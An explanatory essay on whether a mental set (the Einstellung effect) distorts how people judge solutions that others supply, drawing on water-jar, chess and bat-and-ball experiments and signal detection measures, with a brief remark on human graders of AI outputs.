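# Does a Mental Set Distort the Judging of a Solution Someone Else Supplies?

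## What a mental set is, and how judging a solution differs from finding one

A mental set is the tendency of a familiar method to keep someone from finding or using a better one. Psychologists also call it the Einstellung effect, after the German word for attitude. It is one of several ways in which knowledge can hinder problem solving, and Ellis and Reingold (2014), in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, distinguish it from two related effects. Functional fixedness concerns objects, as when people who see a box used as a container have trouble thinking of it as a shelf. Negative transfer concerns associations, as when an old response to a cue makes a new response to the same cue harder to learn. A mental set concerns methods, because the kind of solution that worked on similar problems in the past comes to mind at once and the person never considers the alternatives.

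Most experiments on mental sets measure finding, in which the participant has to produce a solution unaided. In judging, somebody else supplies the solution, with or without the reasons for it, and the judge gives a verdict. A set may matter much less in judging, because the judge doesn't have to do the hard part, which is thinking of the unfamiliar solution. But people use the word "judging" for several tasks, and at least one of them does require the judge to think of an unfamiliar solution.

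### The water jars

Abraham Luchins, an American psychologist, published the standard demonstration of a mental set in 1942. Participants pictured three unmarked jars of known capacity and worked out how to measure a target quantity of water by filling the jars and pouring between them. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) explains the opening problem, in which the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solver fills the 127-unit jar, pours from it to fill the 21-unit jar, and then fills the 3-unit jar from it twice, which leaves 100 units (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). The same method worked for four more practice problems.

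Luchins next gave his participants jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The practised recipe still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does a single subtraction (23 − 3 = 20). This is a two-solution problem, because both the familiar method and a better, less familiar one solve it. After two such problems, he gave them a one-solution problem, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. Here the recipe fails, giving 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42, but the short method still works (28 − 3 = 25).

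*Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet) reports that over 80% of the participants missed the short method on the two-solution problems, and 64% then failed the one-solution problem. In a control group that had skipped the practice problems, only 5% failed it, so practice had made an otherwise easy problem hard enough that people gave up and declared it impossible.

The size of the effect varies widely. Luchins and Luchins (1996), in *Einstellungs-Effekte*, returned to the jars half a century later and compared 54 students at an American technical university with 79 from the 1942 study, all of whom had stuck to the recipe on the last two practice problems. The recipe accounted for 82% of answers to the first pair of two-solution problems in the 1942 group and 56% in the later one. The share of students who failed the one-solution problem was 56% in the 1942 group and 14% in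 the later one. They suggest several reasons, among them that more of the new students had chosen mathematical and technical subjects, that schools had come to rely less on drill, and that some students might have read about the jars in a textbook.

The amount of practice matters too, although Luchins had thought that one practice problem did as much as many. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems. Without practice, 76% used the short method on both of the first two-solution problems and 95% solved the one-solution problem. With 40 practice problems, the figures fell to 7% and 43%. Among the students who did ten, nobody used the short method on both two-solution problems, but everybody solved the one-solution problem. These students were able to find the short method,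 but didn't find it while the long one was working.

Bilalić and colleagues give the obvious explanation that a person whose method produces an answer sees no need to look for a better one. Ninomiya, Terai and Miwa (2022), in *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure*, explain it in terms of feedback. The practised method visibly fails on a one-solution problem, which forces a search, but it works on a two-solution problem and gives no sign of a problem, so any search has to be spontaneous. They tracked students' eye movements on a version of the jar task. Students who eventually found the shorter procedure looked more than the others at information outside the practised procedure while they were still using it. This difference was absent at the start and developed with repetition.

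An expert judge often faces a problem with two solutions, a familiar one that works and a better one that nothing in the problem prompts the expert to look for. Another person may supply the better method, but how much that helps depends on why the expert wasn't already using it. In *An eye for relations*, Chesney, McNeil and colleagues (2013) distinguish a better method that never comes to mind from one that comes to mind but is passed over for the familiar one. They regard only the first as a typical Einstellung effect. Some children, asked to fill the blank in 4 + 7 + 8 = 4 + _, add up every number and answer 23, while their hands sweep under one side of the equation and then the other, as though they had partly grasped that the two sides must balance. Chesney and colleagues see this as a poor choice between available strategies. Supplying a solution brings the better method to mind, but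 the judge may still prefer the familiar one.

Pope-Caldwell and Washburn (2022), in *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy*, come closest to testing this with a task like Luchins's. Sixty-seven undergraduates learned to click two squares and then a triangle. On some later trials the triangle was visible from the start, and clicking it straight away counted as correct. Only 7 of the 67 took this shortcut on most of the trials that allowed it, although eye-tracking showed that people tended to look at the triangle before completing the sequence. The experimenters then showed 34 of them a video of the shortcut and the other 33 a video of the familiar sequence. Afterwards, 24 of the 34 used the shortcut most of the time, compared with 3 of the 33. The other 10 who had seen the shortcut hardly ever used it, even though they had watched somebody do it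 twice.

Showing people the solution had a large effect, but ten still did not use it. The experiment measured only use, and nobody asked those ten whether the shortcut was correct, or whether it was better. Pope-Caldwell and Washburn acknowledge that they could not separate people who thought the shortcut would not work from people who thought they were not supposed to take it. They also report that when Luchins showed his participants the short method, one answer was "You did not teach us that method." This is a complaint about the rules of the exercise and suggests, if anything, that the participant accepted that the method works. Refusing to adopt a solution is therefore weak evidence of having misjudged it.

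### Four tasks that go by the name of judging

Checking whether a solution is correct is the simplest kind of judging. Given the jars 23, 49 and 3 and the supplied solution 23 − 3 = 20, a judge needs to do only one subtraction, and it makes no difference whether the judge would ever have thought of that solution. But a long argument leaves steps out, and a judge who has to fill the gaps must do a little finding too, with whatever methods come to mind first. The more a supplied solution leaves to the reader, the less safe it is to assume that checking it involves no search.

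Rating the quality of a solution requires a standard to compare it with, as well as a check that it is correct, so the rating depends on what other solutions the judge has in mind. For example, 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 and 23 − 3 are both correct ways to get 20. Someone who knows only the long method may well give it full marks, but would mark it down after learning the short one.

Comparing two supplied solutions removes much of that dependence, because the judge can see both. Even a judge with a strong habit of using the long method can tell that one subtraction is shorter than three. Habit no longer keeps the judge from seeing the alternative, though it could still affect the judgment if the familiar solution seems clearer or more natural.

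Deciding whether a better solution exists, unlike checking a supplied one, requires a search. Suppose a judge sees only 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20 and has to say whether a shorter solution exists. Nobody has supplied one, so the judge must look for it, as Luchins's participants had to. The judge can correctly confirm that the supplied solution works and still be wrong in calling it the best available. A set can therefore distort this judgment even if it has no effect on checking. Scoring often includes the same task, because a top mark for efficiency or elegance implies that no other solution is much better.

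These distinctions matter in practice because developers of AI systems employ specialists to grade a model's outputs, and use their verdicts to evaluate or train the model. This practice assumes that judging is easier than finding. The assumption matters little when graders could have solved the problem themselves, but when they could not, the value of their verdicts depends on it. The jar experiment gives the assumption some support, since 23 − 3 = 20 is trivial to check and most people failed to find it. It also shows a limit, since the assumption holds much better for checking and comparing solutions than for judging whether a better one exists. If graders reject sound but unusual solutions, training on their verdicts can push a model away from such solutions. *Innovating with Generative AI*, a 2026 paper on human bottlenecks, counts mental sets and what it calls expert myopia among the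 limits on people who work with AI, though it discusses the difficulty of coming up with ideas and does not address verdicts.

### Strictness and discrimination

A judge can reject a correct solution, which is a false rejection, or accept a wrong one, which is a false acceptance. Counting only one kind of error is misleading, because a judge who accepts everything never makes a false rejection. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, avoids this problem by describing performance with two numbers. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw & Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas.

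Signal detection theory assumes that each solution gives the judge an impression of correctness, which varies in strength. Correct solutions make a stronger impression on average, but some wrong solutions make a stronger impression than some correct ones. The judge accepts any solution whose impression exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average impression from correct solutions and the average from wrong ones, in standard deviations. It measures how well the judge tells them apart. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. It measures how strong an impression the judge requires to accept a solution.

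Both follow from two observable shares. Let H be the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts and F the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(.50) is 0, z(.90) is 1.282 and z(.30) is −0.524. A d' of 0 means that the judge cannot tell correct from wrong. A positive c means a strict judge and a negative c a lenient one, though some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning.

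Of three invented graders, the lenient one has d' = 1.282 + 0.524 = 1.81 and c = −½(1.282 − 0.524) = −0.38. The same calculation gives the values for the other two.

| Grader | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | .90 | .30 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Strict | .70 | .10 | 1.81 | +0.38 |
| Undiscerning | .70 | .30 | 1.05 | 0 |

The lenient and strict graders are equally good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and differ only in how much it takes to satisfy them. The undiscerning grader is worse at telling correct from incorrect. If an experimenter had shown all three only correct solutions, the strict and undiscerning graders would each have rejected 30% of them, and nobody could have told which grader was strict and which was undiscerning. An experiment on unusual solutions therefore needs to include some that are wrong.

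The percentage of right verdicts doesn't solve this problem, because it depends on what share of the solutions are correct. If 90% of the solutions in a batch are correct, the lenient grader gives the right verdict on 88% of the batch and the strict one on 72%. If only 10% are correct, the lenient grader is right on 72% and the strict one on 88%.

Experts can disagree simply because their thresholds differ. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that in 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which people in the field found disturbing and mysterious. Part of the reason turned out to be that some radiologists were stricter than others. The remedy was to have radiologists review all the images leniently and then recheck the positive ones strictly.

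d' is independent of the judge's strictness only if the impressions from correct and from wrong solutions both follow normal curves with the same spread. Graded ratings can be used to test this assumption, but simple accept-or-reject verdicts cannot. Choosing between two solutions side by side avoids the need for a threshold, since the judge picks whichever makes the stronger impression. But this holds only if the judge has no prior leaning towards one of the options, and when only one solution is familiar, whether the judge has such a leaning is the question under study.

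### Four ways a set could matter to a judge

The mildest possibility is that a set only blocks search. People fail to think of the unfamiliar solution, but once they see it, they judge it as well as any other. In that case, d' and c should be the same for familiar and unfamiliar solutions of equal difficulty. The set would impair judgment only when judges have to decide whether a better solution exists, or rate quality against an alternative they must think of themselves.

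A set might also steer attention while the judge is checking. Bilalić and McLeod report that chess players kept looking at the squares that mattered for a familiar checkmate while they believed they were searching for a quicker one. Someone reading an unfamiliar proof might similarly look for the intermediate results of the usual method and miss the step the proof depends on. If so, sensitivity should be lower for unfamiliar solutions. Errors should rise in both directions, because a judge looking in the wrong place will miss flaws as readily as merits. The effect should also grow with the amount of work a solution leaves to the reader, and be close to nil for 23 − 3 = 20.

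A set may also raise the standard for unfamiliar methods, so that the judge understands the solution but needs more convincing. In that case d' should stay the same and c should rise, with the judge wrongly rejecting more unfamiliar solutions and wrongly accepting fewer. A grader with the table's lenient figures for familiar solutions and its strict figures for unfamiliar ones would fit this prediction exactly. Such a grader would not necessarily be making a mistake. If unfamiliar solutions in some field are more often wrong, it is sensible to hold them to a stricter standard, and the shift is a distortion only when it is larger than their track record warrants. A rise in c could also have more than one cause. H and F would fall in the same way whether the judge had decided to be strict or unfamiliar solutions, correct and wrong alike, simply felt less right.

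In all three of these cases, the judge has the set before seeing the solution. The supplied solution can also become the set. Bilalić and McLeod give the example of a doctor who takes over a patient from a colleague. Accepting the colleague's diagnosis is easier than rethinking the case, and the diagnosis can keep the second doctor from noticing details that contradict it. This doesn't require a long habit, so a judge without any preferred method could be as vulnerable as an expert, or more so. The prediction is that judges who see a solution first will accept it more readily, and be worse at thinking of alternatives, than judges who work on the problem before they look.

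More than one of these effects could occur at once, and they could work in opposite directions. A raised standard makes the judge more likely to reject a solution, while a supplied solution that dominates the judge's thinking is more likely to be accepted. An experiment that recorded only how often people accepted an unusual solution could find no difference even if both effects were present.

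## Chess masters who missed a shorter mate, and what they said when shown it

The students who solved Luchins's water-jar problems had practised the long method for only a few minutes, too little to become experts. Chess allows a better test because strong players have relied on some methods for years and a rating system measures their strength. On the Elo scale, the average rated player has 1500 points and the standard deviation is 200. A typical Candidate Master, at about 2100, is therefore three standard deviations above average, and a Grand Master, at over 2500, is more than five.

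Bilalić and colleagues turned to chess because they found the earlier evidence for inflexible experts unconvincing. In one experiment, bridge experts had more trouble than novices adapting to deep changes in the rules, but such changes make bridge a different game. In another, waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. But carrying drinks for a living doesn't make someone an expert at a laboratory test, and a better-controlled version of the test had the opposite result.

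Bilalić and colleagues describe a 1990 study in which the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma tested experts in their own field, using a chess version of the jar experiment. Twelve players first solved four problems by smothered mate, a well-known checkmate in which the king's own pieces block its escape. They were then given a position that allowed this mate but also had two shorter solutions, and ten of the twelve missed both. Half of the players then practised one of the shorter solutions, and half practised the other. When they saw the position again, they found the shorter solution they had practised and missed the other one.

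In a further experiment, Saariluoma gave six players positions with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. They chose the better one 11% of the time and the familiar one 67% of the time. Six other players of matching strength saw similar positions with one piece on a different square, so that the familiar solution failed. They succeeded 69% of the time.

Bilalić and colleagues thought these experiments left the question of experts open. Saariluoma had told the players to find a checkmate as fast as possible, which left them little time to reconsider. The smothered-mate experiment had no problem with only one solution, so some players may have missed the shorter mates because they didn't know the pattern. Most of the players were also not very strong, with only three rated above 2100.

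### A five-move mate hides a three-move mate

Bilalić and colleagues left out the practice problems in their first experiment because strong players already know the smothered mate well. In that mate, White gives up the queen to draw an enemy piece onto the king's only escape square, and a knight then gives mate. This takes five moves in the position they used, while a less familiar mate takes three. Both start with the same queen check, which drives the king into the corner. The smothered mate continues with a knight check, while the shorter mate continues with the queen moving to h6, where it threatens mate on two squares and Black can't defend both. Because the two lines first differ at White's second move, a player has to picture the board one move ahead to see that there is a choice.

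Thirty-four experts looked for the shortest way to win, thinking aloud and with no time limit. All of them saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. All six Grand Masters found the three-move mate, as did three of the six International Masters and two of the 11 Masters. None of the 11 Candidate Masters found it.

The players who had missed the three-move mate then saw a second position, identical except that one black bishop stood on a different square. The bishop now guarded the square the knight needed, so the smothered mate failed, but the three-move mate still worked. All of these players found it, in an average of 23 seconds for International Masters, 44 for Masters and 120 for Candidate Masters. They had known enough to solve the first problem, but the familiar mate had kept them from doing so.

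Lack of effort doesn't explain the failures. On the first board, the players who found the shorter mate spent a median of 7 to 10 seconds looking for it, depending on their level, and those who missed it spent 8 or 9. But nobody looked for long, even though there was no time limit.

The experimenters showed these players a position but never the moves of the shorter mate, so the results concern finding a solution rather than judging one that someone else supplies. The players who failed wrongly concluded that the smothered mate was the shortest solution. To reach that conclusion they had to search for a shorter one, as with the water jars, and their mental set had impaired that search.

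The masters were right that the smothered mate wins. Bilalić and colleagues asked for the shortest win rather than the best move because they thought it difficult to argue that the shorter mate was better when both lines force checkmate. A player who rated the two equally as ways of winning would not have misjudged either.

### How strong the effect was

Bilalić and colleagues gave 24 weaker players only the board on which the smothered mate fails, to see how hard the three-move mate is to find when nothing distracts from it. They compared these players with the experts who had faced the original board to measure the effect.

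| Experts, both mates possible | Found the short mate | Weaker players, only the short mate possible | Found the short mate |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters (+5 SD) | 50% | Class A (+2 SD) | 63% |
| Masters (+4 SD) | 18% | Class B (+1 SD) | 13% |
| Candidate Masters (+3 SD) | 0% | Class C (average) | 0% |

The two groups in each row did about equally well, although their ratings lie three standard deviations apart. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the familiar mate reduced the experts to the level of the weaker players. In an ordinary game, players that much weaker have practically no chance of beating the experts.

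The estimate is rough because each group of weaker players had only eight members, so one person makes up 13% of a group. In the bottom row, both groups scored zero, and Candidate Masters who all failed would match any other group that failed, however weak. Bilalić and colleagues also tried the original board on a number of players below Candidate Master, and all of them missed the shorter mate, so the comparison doesn't mean that expertise made people worse than amateurs at the same task.

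A second experiment, with 36 different experts, gave a similar result on more ordinary positions. This time the players had up to five minutes to find the best move. In one position, a knight check wins a rook for a knight, but a less obvious queen sacrifice forces mate. On the four harder positions, International Masters and Grand Masters found the best move 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. Weaker players who saw versions without the familiar option found it 91%, 66% and 47% of the time. Again, every expert who had missed a best move found it when the familiar option was gone.

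The strongest players often avoided the mental set. International Masters and Grand Masters saw the best move immediately in half of cases, compared with 9% for Candidate Masters. On a fifth, easier position, every expert found the best move despite the familiar one. Whether an expert misses the better solution therefore depends on how hard it is for that expert, which a title alone doesn't reliably predict.

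### Where the players looked

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, describe how they tracked the eye movements of two new groups of Candidate Masters on the smothered-mate problem. One group saw a board with both mates, and the other saw one with only the shorter mate. Three squares mattered only for the smothered mate and four only for the shorter mate. The experimenters measured how long each player looked at each set of squares in the first ten seconds, in the last five, and in four equal periods between.

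The players with both mates available all said they were looking for a shorter solution after spotting the smothered mate. But their eyes kept returning to the squares of the smothered mate until they gave up, and they spent little time on other squares. None found the shorter mate. The players in the other group all found it. They divided their attention at first, then concentrated on the right squares shortly before announcing the answer.

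Bilalić and colleagues infer that a player's first idea directs their attention to whatever fits it, without their noticing. Eye movements can't fully establish this, since players still thinking about a smothered mate will naturally look at its squares. But the recordings rule out the simplest reading of the players' reports, that they searched the whole board evenly and were unlucky.

If misdirected attention is why players miss the shorter mate, showing them the solution should partly correct the problem, because nobody can follow the move "queen to h6" without looking at h6. A hint or a solution with gaps should help less. This is an inference from the eye-tracking, which did not include any supplied moves.

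The mental set also seems to have persisted after the familiar solution was gone. In the same 2010 review, Bilalić and colleagues report that experts who had struggled with the first board needed 78 seconds to find the mate on the second, while experts of similar strength who saw only the second board needed 37 seconds.

The 37-second figure is uncertain because Bilalić and McLeod's 2014 magazine article gives it instead as the average time five experts took to settle on the smothered mate when both mates were available. The review and the article could both be right by coincidence, but a mix-up seems more likely. The review's version is somewhat more credible because the review is more technical and gives the figure as part of a comparison. That version is the only evidence that players took twice as long, but their failure to find the shorter mate does not depend on it.

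### When the familiar move is a blunder

A smothered mate that takes longer than necessary is still a good solution. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested whether players are equally attached to a familiar move that is bad. They gave 17 experts and 17 unrated club players, whom they call novices, up to three minutes to choose White's best move in each of 12 positions. In four of these, one corner of the board resembled a familiar checkmate, but a black piece prevented it and the best move was elsewhere on the board. The tempting move in that corner was fairly good in one position and a blunder in the other three.

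Where the tempting move was fairly good, eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose it. In the three positions where it was a blunder, no expert chose it and most novices avoided it. Eye movements followed the same pattern. The experts who found the best move in the first position gradually looked away from the tempting corner, while the players who chose the tempting move did not. In the blunder positions, experts and novices gradually looked elsewhere.

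Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a blunder gives players feedback, much as a jar problem with only one solution does. But they compared one position with a fairly good move to three with blunders, and every player saw the fairly good move first. Some players may have become more suspicious by the time they reached the blunders.

A flaw in a familiar move probably helps players find a better one only when the flaw is easy to see. In one position in Bilalić and colleagues' second experiment, the familiar move loses the game by force. All the players noticed that move first, and only 13% of Candidate Masters found the best move, their worst result on any of the positions.

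The players' later comments in Sheridan and Reingold's study are closer to evidence on judging. Of the 16 who chose the fairly good move, two experts and four novices had believed that it was, or led to, checkmate. One novice said, "By moving the bishop in, it is a checkmate." These six accepted a false claim about the move because the position looked like one they knew. They had thought of the move themselves rather than judging a supplied solution, but their mistake suggests that a grader who knows a method well could make errors in favour of solutions that resemble it, such as approving a flawed one, as well as errors against unfamiliar solutions.

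### Twelve experts who saw both mates

Bilalić and colleagues came closer to testing judgment when they showed twelve other experts both mates and asked what percentage of players at each level would find the shorter one. The same twelve also made predictions for the four harder positions in the second experiment.

| Position and players | Predicted to find the best solution | Found it |
|---|---|---|
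| Smothered mate: International Masters | 86% | 50% |
| Smothered mate: Masters | 74% | 18% |
| Smothered mate: Candidate Masters | 59% | 0% |
| Four other positions: International Masters and Grand Masters | 97% | 92% |
| Four other positions: Masters | 89% | 69% |
| Four other positions: Candidate Masters | 73% | 35% |

The twelve were too optimistic in every row, most of all about the weaker experts. One told the experimenters to find a harder problem and added that "No Master would miss [the shorter solution] in this position," although nine of the 11 Masters had missed it.

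These experts were probably no better at finding the mate than the people they were making predictions about. Their average rating was 2231, between the typical Candidate Master and the typical Master in the experiment. Bilalić and colleagues fitted a curve to the experiment's results that gives a player a 1% chance of finding the shorter mate at a rating of 2150, about 3% at 2231 and 12% at 2350. Most of the twelve would therefore have missed the mate on their own, yet they thought it easy once they saw it.

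One would expect this if a set only blocks search. Bilalić and colleagues explain their results with a two-stage model, in which a player first recalls a solution and then searches briefly for a better one. They think that in the smothered-mate problem, players mostly used this search to check that a recalled solution worked. Ordinary experts failed because they didn't recall the short mate in the few seconds they spent looking. If someone shows them the mate, they don't have to recall it and only have to check three forced moves.

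The predictions are still indirect evidence, because nobody asked the twelve experts whether the shorter mate was correct. The experimenters presented it as a solution, and the experts took it as one. They saw no faulty mate alongside it, so their answers can't be used to measure their sensitivity or their criterion. They also didn't have to commit to the smothered mate before seeing the alternative, and a judge who has just declared the familiar solution the shortest may be less receptive than one who sees both together. And a three-move forced mate is among the easiest chess solutions to check, so it is a weak test of whether a set can disturb checking.

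The experts clearly underestimated how hard the short mate was to find because they failed to allow for the effect of the familiar solution beside it. A prediction of 74% would not have been too high for the short mate on its own, since all the Masters solved the problem when there was no smothered mate to distract them. A grader could make the same mistake, accepting a supplied answer as correct but giving it too little credit for ingenuity because it looks obvious once it is on the page.

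Outside the laboratory, players often judge other people's moves when they analyze a finished game, and some grandmasters have done so by studying the moves of the chess program AlphaZero. Sheridan and Lahaye (2014), in *Psychological warfare and Einstellung effect (1)*, describe players who think they chose the best move, learn of a better one in the analysis afterwards, and ask themselves why they missed it. Players who ask this have already accepted the better move. The paper describes a common experience without measuring it, and it leaves out cases where a player dismissed a better move and never learned of the mistake.

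Sheridan and Reingold asked three International Masters and two Grand Masters, none of whom had taken part as players, to rate every chosen move from 1 for a blunder to 10 for a very strong move. These five were judging other people's moves, as a grader does, but Sheridan and Reingold used the ratings to score the players and not to test the raters. The experts came out well ahead of the novices both in these ratings and in the scores from two chess programs far stronger than any of the raters, which suggests that the ratings were broadly sound. That agreement is too general to show whether the raters were harder on unfamiliar moves. Sheridan and Reingold also don't report asking the raters to choose a move of their own first, which could have fixed a familiar move in their minds.

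### A correct plan that players thought of and rejected

The third experiment by Bilalić and colleagues suggests the opposite. Twelve specialists in a particular line of play (five Grand Masters, four Masters and three Candidate Masters) had up to ten minutes to look at each of three positions from it. In the first position, Black's best plan is to push a pawn to g5. White can capture the pawn, but Black gets good squares for the knights and wins the pawn back.

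In the second position, a white bishop is on e2 instead of d3. White can now keep the extra pawn, so the push is a mistake. All 12 specialists already knew the first two positions and got both right. In the third position, the bishop is still on e2, but one of White's knights has moved to b3 and cannot return in time to fight for the important squares, so the push is again the best plan.

Only four players chose the push, all of them Grand Masters. The fifth Grand Master and the other seven players failed. Most of the players mentioned the push but discarded it because they thought it was bad. The successful players were dissatisfied with the other plans as well, so they went back to the push, examined it in more detail, and saw what the other changes on the board had made possible.

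In the smothered-mate problem, players failed because they never thought of the better solution. Here most players did think of it but misjudged it. Someone who is given a solution still has to judge it, so if a mental set can distort how players judge their own ideas, it might also distort how they judge another person's.

Most of these specialists accepted the push in the first position and rejected it in the other two, as a player who went by the bishop alone would. They rejected it both where the plan fails and where it works. This looks like a loss of sensitivity, with the bishop drawing attention away from the knight. But the players could also have become stricter, needing more convincing to take up a plan they had just rejected. Three positions are too few to separate these explanations.

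It is also uncertain how much of the failure was due to a mental set. Every player saw the second position before the third, so there was no comparison group of specialists who tried the third without having just rejected the plan. The third position may simply be very hard. The players who solved it had a median rating of 2547, compared with 2258 for those who didn't, and Bilalić and colleagues accept that the best players evaluated the position better, partly because they knew more.

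Nobody suggested the plan to the players in this experiment. If a colleague had, the way they presented it would probably have mattered. Most of the players had already thought of pushing the pawn and rejected it, so suggesting only that move would have told them nothing new. If the colleague had also shown how Black's knight retreats and then comes back to a better square, that would have done much of the assessment for the players.

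### "No, it is impossible"

One player's reaction in the eye-tracking study sounds like an expert rejecting a better solution. After the players found the three-move mate on the second board, the experimenters told them the same mate had been possible on the first. Bilalić and McLeod report that the players were shocked. One said, "No, it is impossible," and insisted that it must be a different problem.

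This player had found the mate a moment earlier and called it "such a simple solution." He or she accepted that it worked, but could not believe having missed something so easy. The twelve experts made a similar mistake about other people when they greatly overestimated how many players would find the mate.

Taken literally, though, the remark includes the false claim that a solution, the three-move mate, did not work on the first board. The player's reason, "I would have noticed," is an inference from the player's own skill and doesn't involve looking at the moves. Anyone could have corrected the error by putting the bishop back and playing through the mate.

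An expert needs longer to judge someone else's solution when it is long and unusual, and may then give more weight to the thought that a good solution of that kind would already have come to mind. That thought has some basis, since strong players do notice most simple mates, but it is least reliable when a familiar solution is available. The 11 Masters in the first experiment had a familiar solution available, and nine of them would have been wrong to rely on that thought.

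## Reasoning puzzles in which the answer is supplied, with and without reasons

The chess experts who saw both mates had no trouble accepting the shorter one. In some reasoning puzzles, though, many people keep a wrong answer even after someone tells them the right one. The best-known example is the bat-and-ball problem, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described in 2002. In one version, a bat and a ball cost $110 in total, and the bat costs $100 more than the ball. The question is how much the ball costs.

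Most people answer $10. Drossbucket's *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018) quotes Kahneman and Frederick's explanation that the total in the original version, $1.10, separates naturally into $1 and 10 cents. *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, by the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd, describes a later experiment suggesting that most people reach that answer by subtracting one figure from the other.

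The ball costs $5 and the bat $105, which add up to $110 and differ by the required $100. If the ball cost $10, the bat would have to cost $110, and the total would be $120. A $100 bat and a $10 ball do add up to $110, but they differ by only $90. Working out the answer takes a little algebra, while testing one takes an addition and a subtraction.

### Telling people the answer

Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick returned to the bat-and-ball problem in *The formation and revision of intuitions* (2023), which reports 59 studies with 72,310 participants. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) quotes the main results. Meyer and Frederick first tried warning people to be careful, in five studies with 3,219 participants. In one comparison, 13% of people solved the problem without a warning, compared with 23% of those who read that many people miss it. Across the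 studies and wordings, the effect of a warning on the share who solved it ranged from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 17.

Meyer and Frederick then told people that the tempting answer was wrong, in eight experiments with 7,766 participants. In five of these, about half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the words "HINT: 10 cents is not the answer" beside the blank, and their success rate was 17 to 23 percentage points higher than the others'. In the other three, everybody answered first, then saw the hint and had a chance to revise, which raised the success rate by 16 to 22 points. Many people still failed, and in some experiments most did. Meyer and Frederick call people who correct themselves after the hint "careless" and people who don't "hopeless", whether they are unable or unwilling to do so.

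The hint rules out one answer and leaves people to find another, so it tests how well they find an answer more than how well they judge one. Meyer and Frederick supplied the right answer in two further studies. In one, with 2,002 participants, they asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5 before responding. In the other, with 1,001 participants, they stated that the answer was $5. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) quotes the instruction that followed: "Please enter the number 5 in the blank below."

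| What people read after the problem | Answered $5 |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 13% |
| A request to consider $10 | 19% |
| A request to consider $5 | 31% |
| A statement that the answer is $5, and an instruction to enter 5 | 77% |

The request to consider $10, which Meyer mentioned in an online comment on the paper, is a useful control. It gave people no help with the right answer, but it raised the success rate by 6 percentage points. The request to consider $5, the right answer, raised it by about 18, so perhaps a third of that gain came from prompting people to think again and the rest from showing them the answer. More than two-thirds of the people asked to consider $5 still wrote something else, although they needed only simple arithmetic to confirm that $5 was right.

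### Inattention, incentives and misreading

The 23% who failed to enter 5 may not have been reading properly. Meyer and Frederick ran both studies on Google Consumer Surveys, which makes people answer a question before they can see the web page they came for. Commenters on *A Bat and Ball made me Sad*, an online discussion of the paper, argued that such people want to get rid of the question as fast as possible. Meyer replied that 80% of the wrong entries were the number 10. About 18% of all participants therefore typed 10, and about 5% typed something else. Random typing could explain the 5%, but typing 10 takes more work than copying a 5, because participants have to go back to the two prices and subtract.

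That reply doesn't fully rule out inattention. The problem comes before the instruction, so a hurried reader could think of 10 and never read the last two lines. But hurry can't be the main reason people miss the ordinary problem. One commenter cited a study in which a warning raised the average response time on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, from 22 to 33 seconds, while the success rate fell from 34% to 25%. On another panel, the time rose from 21 to 37 seconds and the success rate from 43% to 52%.

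Nobody paid the participants for correct answers. Marginal Revolution wanted to see a version with payment but doubted that it would change the result much. Meyer points to two studies by other economists on the ordinary problem, in which small rewards did almost nothing and an offer of a full month's salary to students in Nairobi raised the success rate by 13 points. Some people also believe their wrong answer. Of 22 Yale undergraduates who had answered 10 cents, 16 chose to receive $2 if they were right rather than $1 for certain, which makes sense only if they thought their answer was more likely right than wrong.

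The instruction to enter 5 may also have looked like a trap. A commenter pointed out that test questions don't normally contain their answers, so people may have worked the problem out for themselves and felt pleased to have caught the trick. Meyer conceded that paying people for accuracy might even lower the 77%, although he would bet on a rise. Suspicion would explain why people didn't simply copy the number, but not why they answered 10, because anyone who tested $5 against the two statements in the problem would have found that it fits.

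These people probably solved the problem again in their own way, got $10, and rejected the supplied answer because it was different, without ever testing $5. A grader who checks an answer by redoing the problem and comparing results runs the same risk, because any mistake in the grader's method will also be in the check.

Misreading is harder to rule out. Someone who reads that the bat costs $100, when it costs $100 more than the ball, is correct to accept $10 and reject $5 for the problem as they understand it. Psychologists have often described this error as an unconscious swap of a hard problem for an easier one, though *The bat-and-ball problem* (2019) presents evidence that people are partly conscious of what they are doing.

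Another of Meyer and Frederick's experiments suggests that misreading isn't the only problem. In CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*, Meyer describes telling one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10, while another group solved the problem and mostly arrived at the same prices. The experimenters then asked everyone whether the two prices differed by $100. Three-quarters of the people who had produced those prices themselves thought so, compared with hardly anyone in the group that had been given them.

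A difference in ability can't account for this. Most people in the group that solved the problem produced the wrong prices, so the other group must have included many people who would have done the same, yet they subtracted correctly. Committing to an answer apparently made people get a calculation wrong that they could otherwise do. But these people were checking their own answer, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have misjudged someone else's. It does suggest that someone who has already got a problem wrong may judge an answer to it less well than someone who has never tried it.

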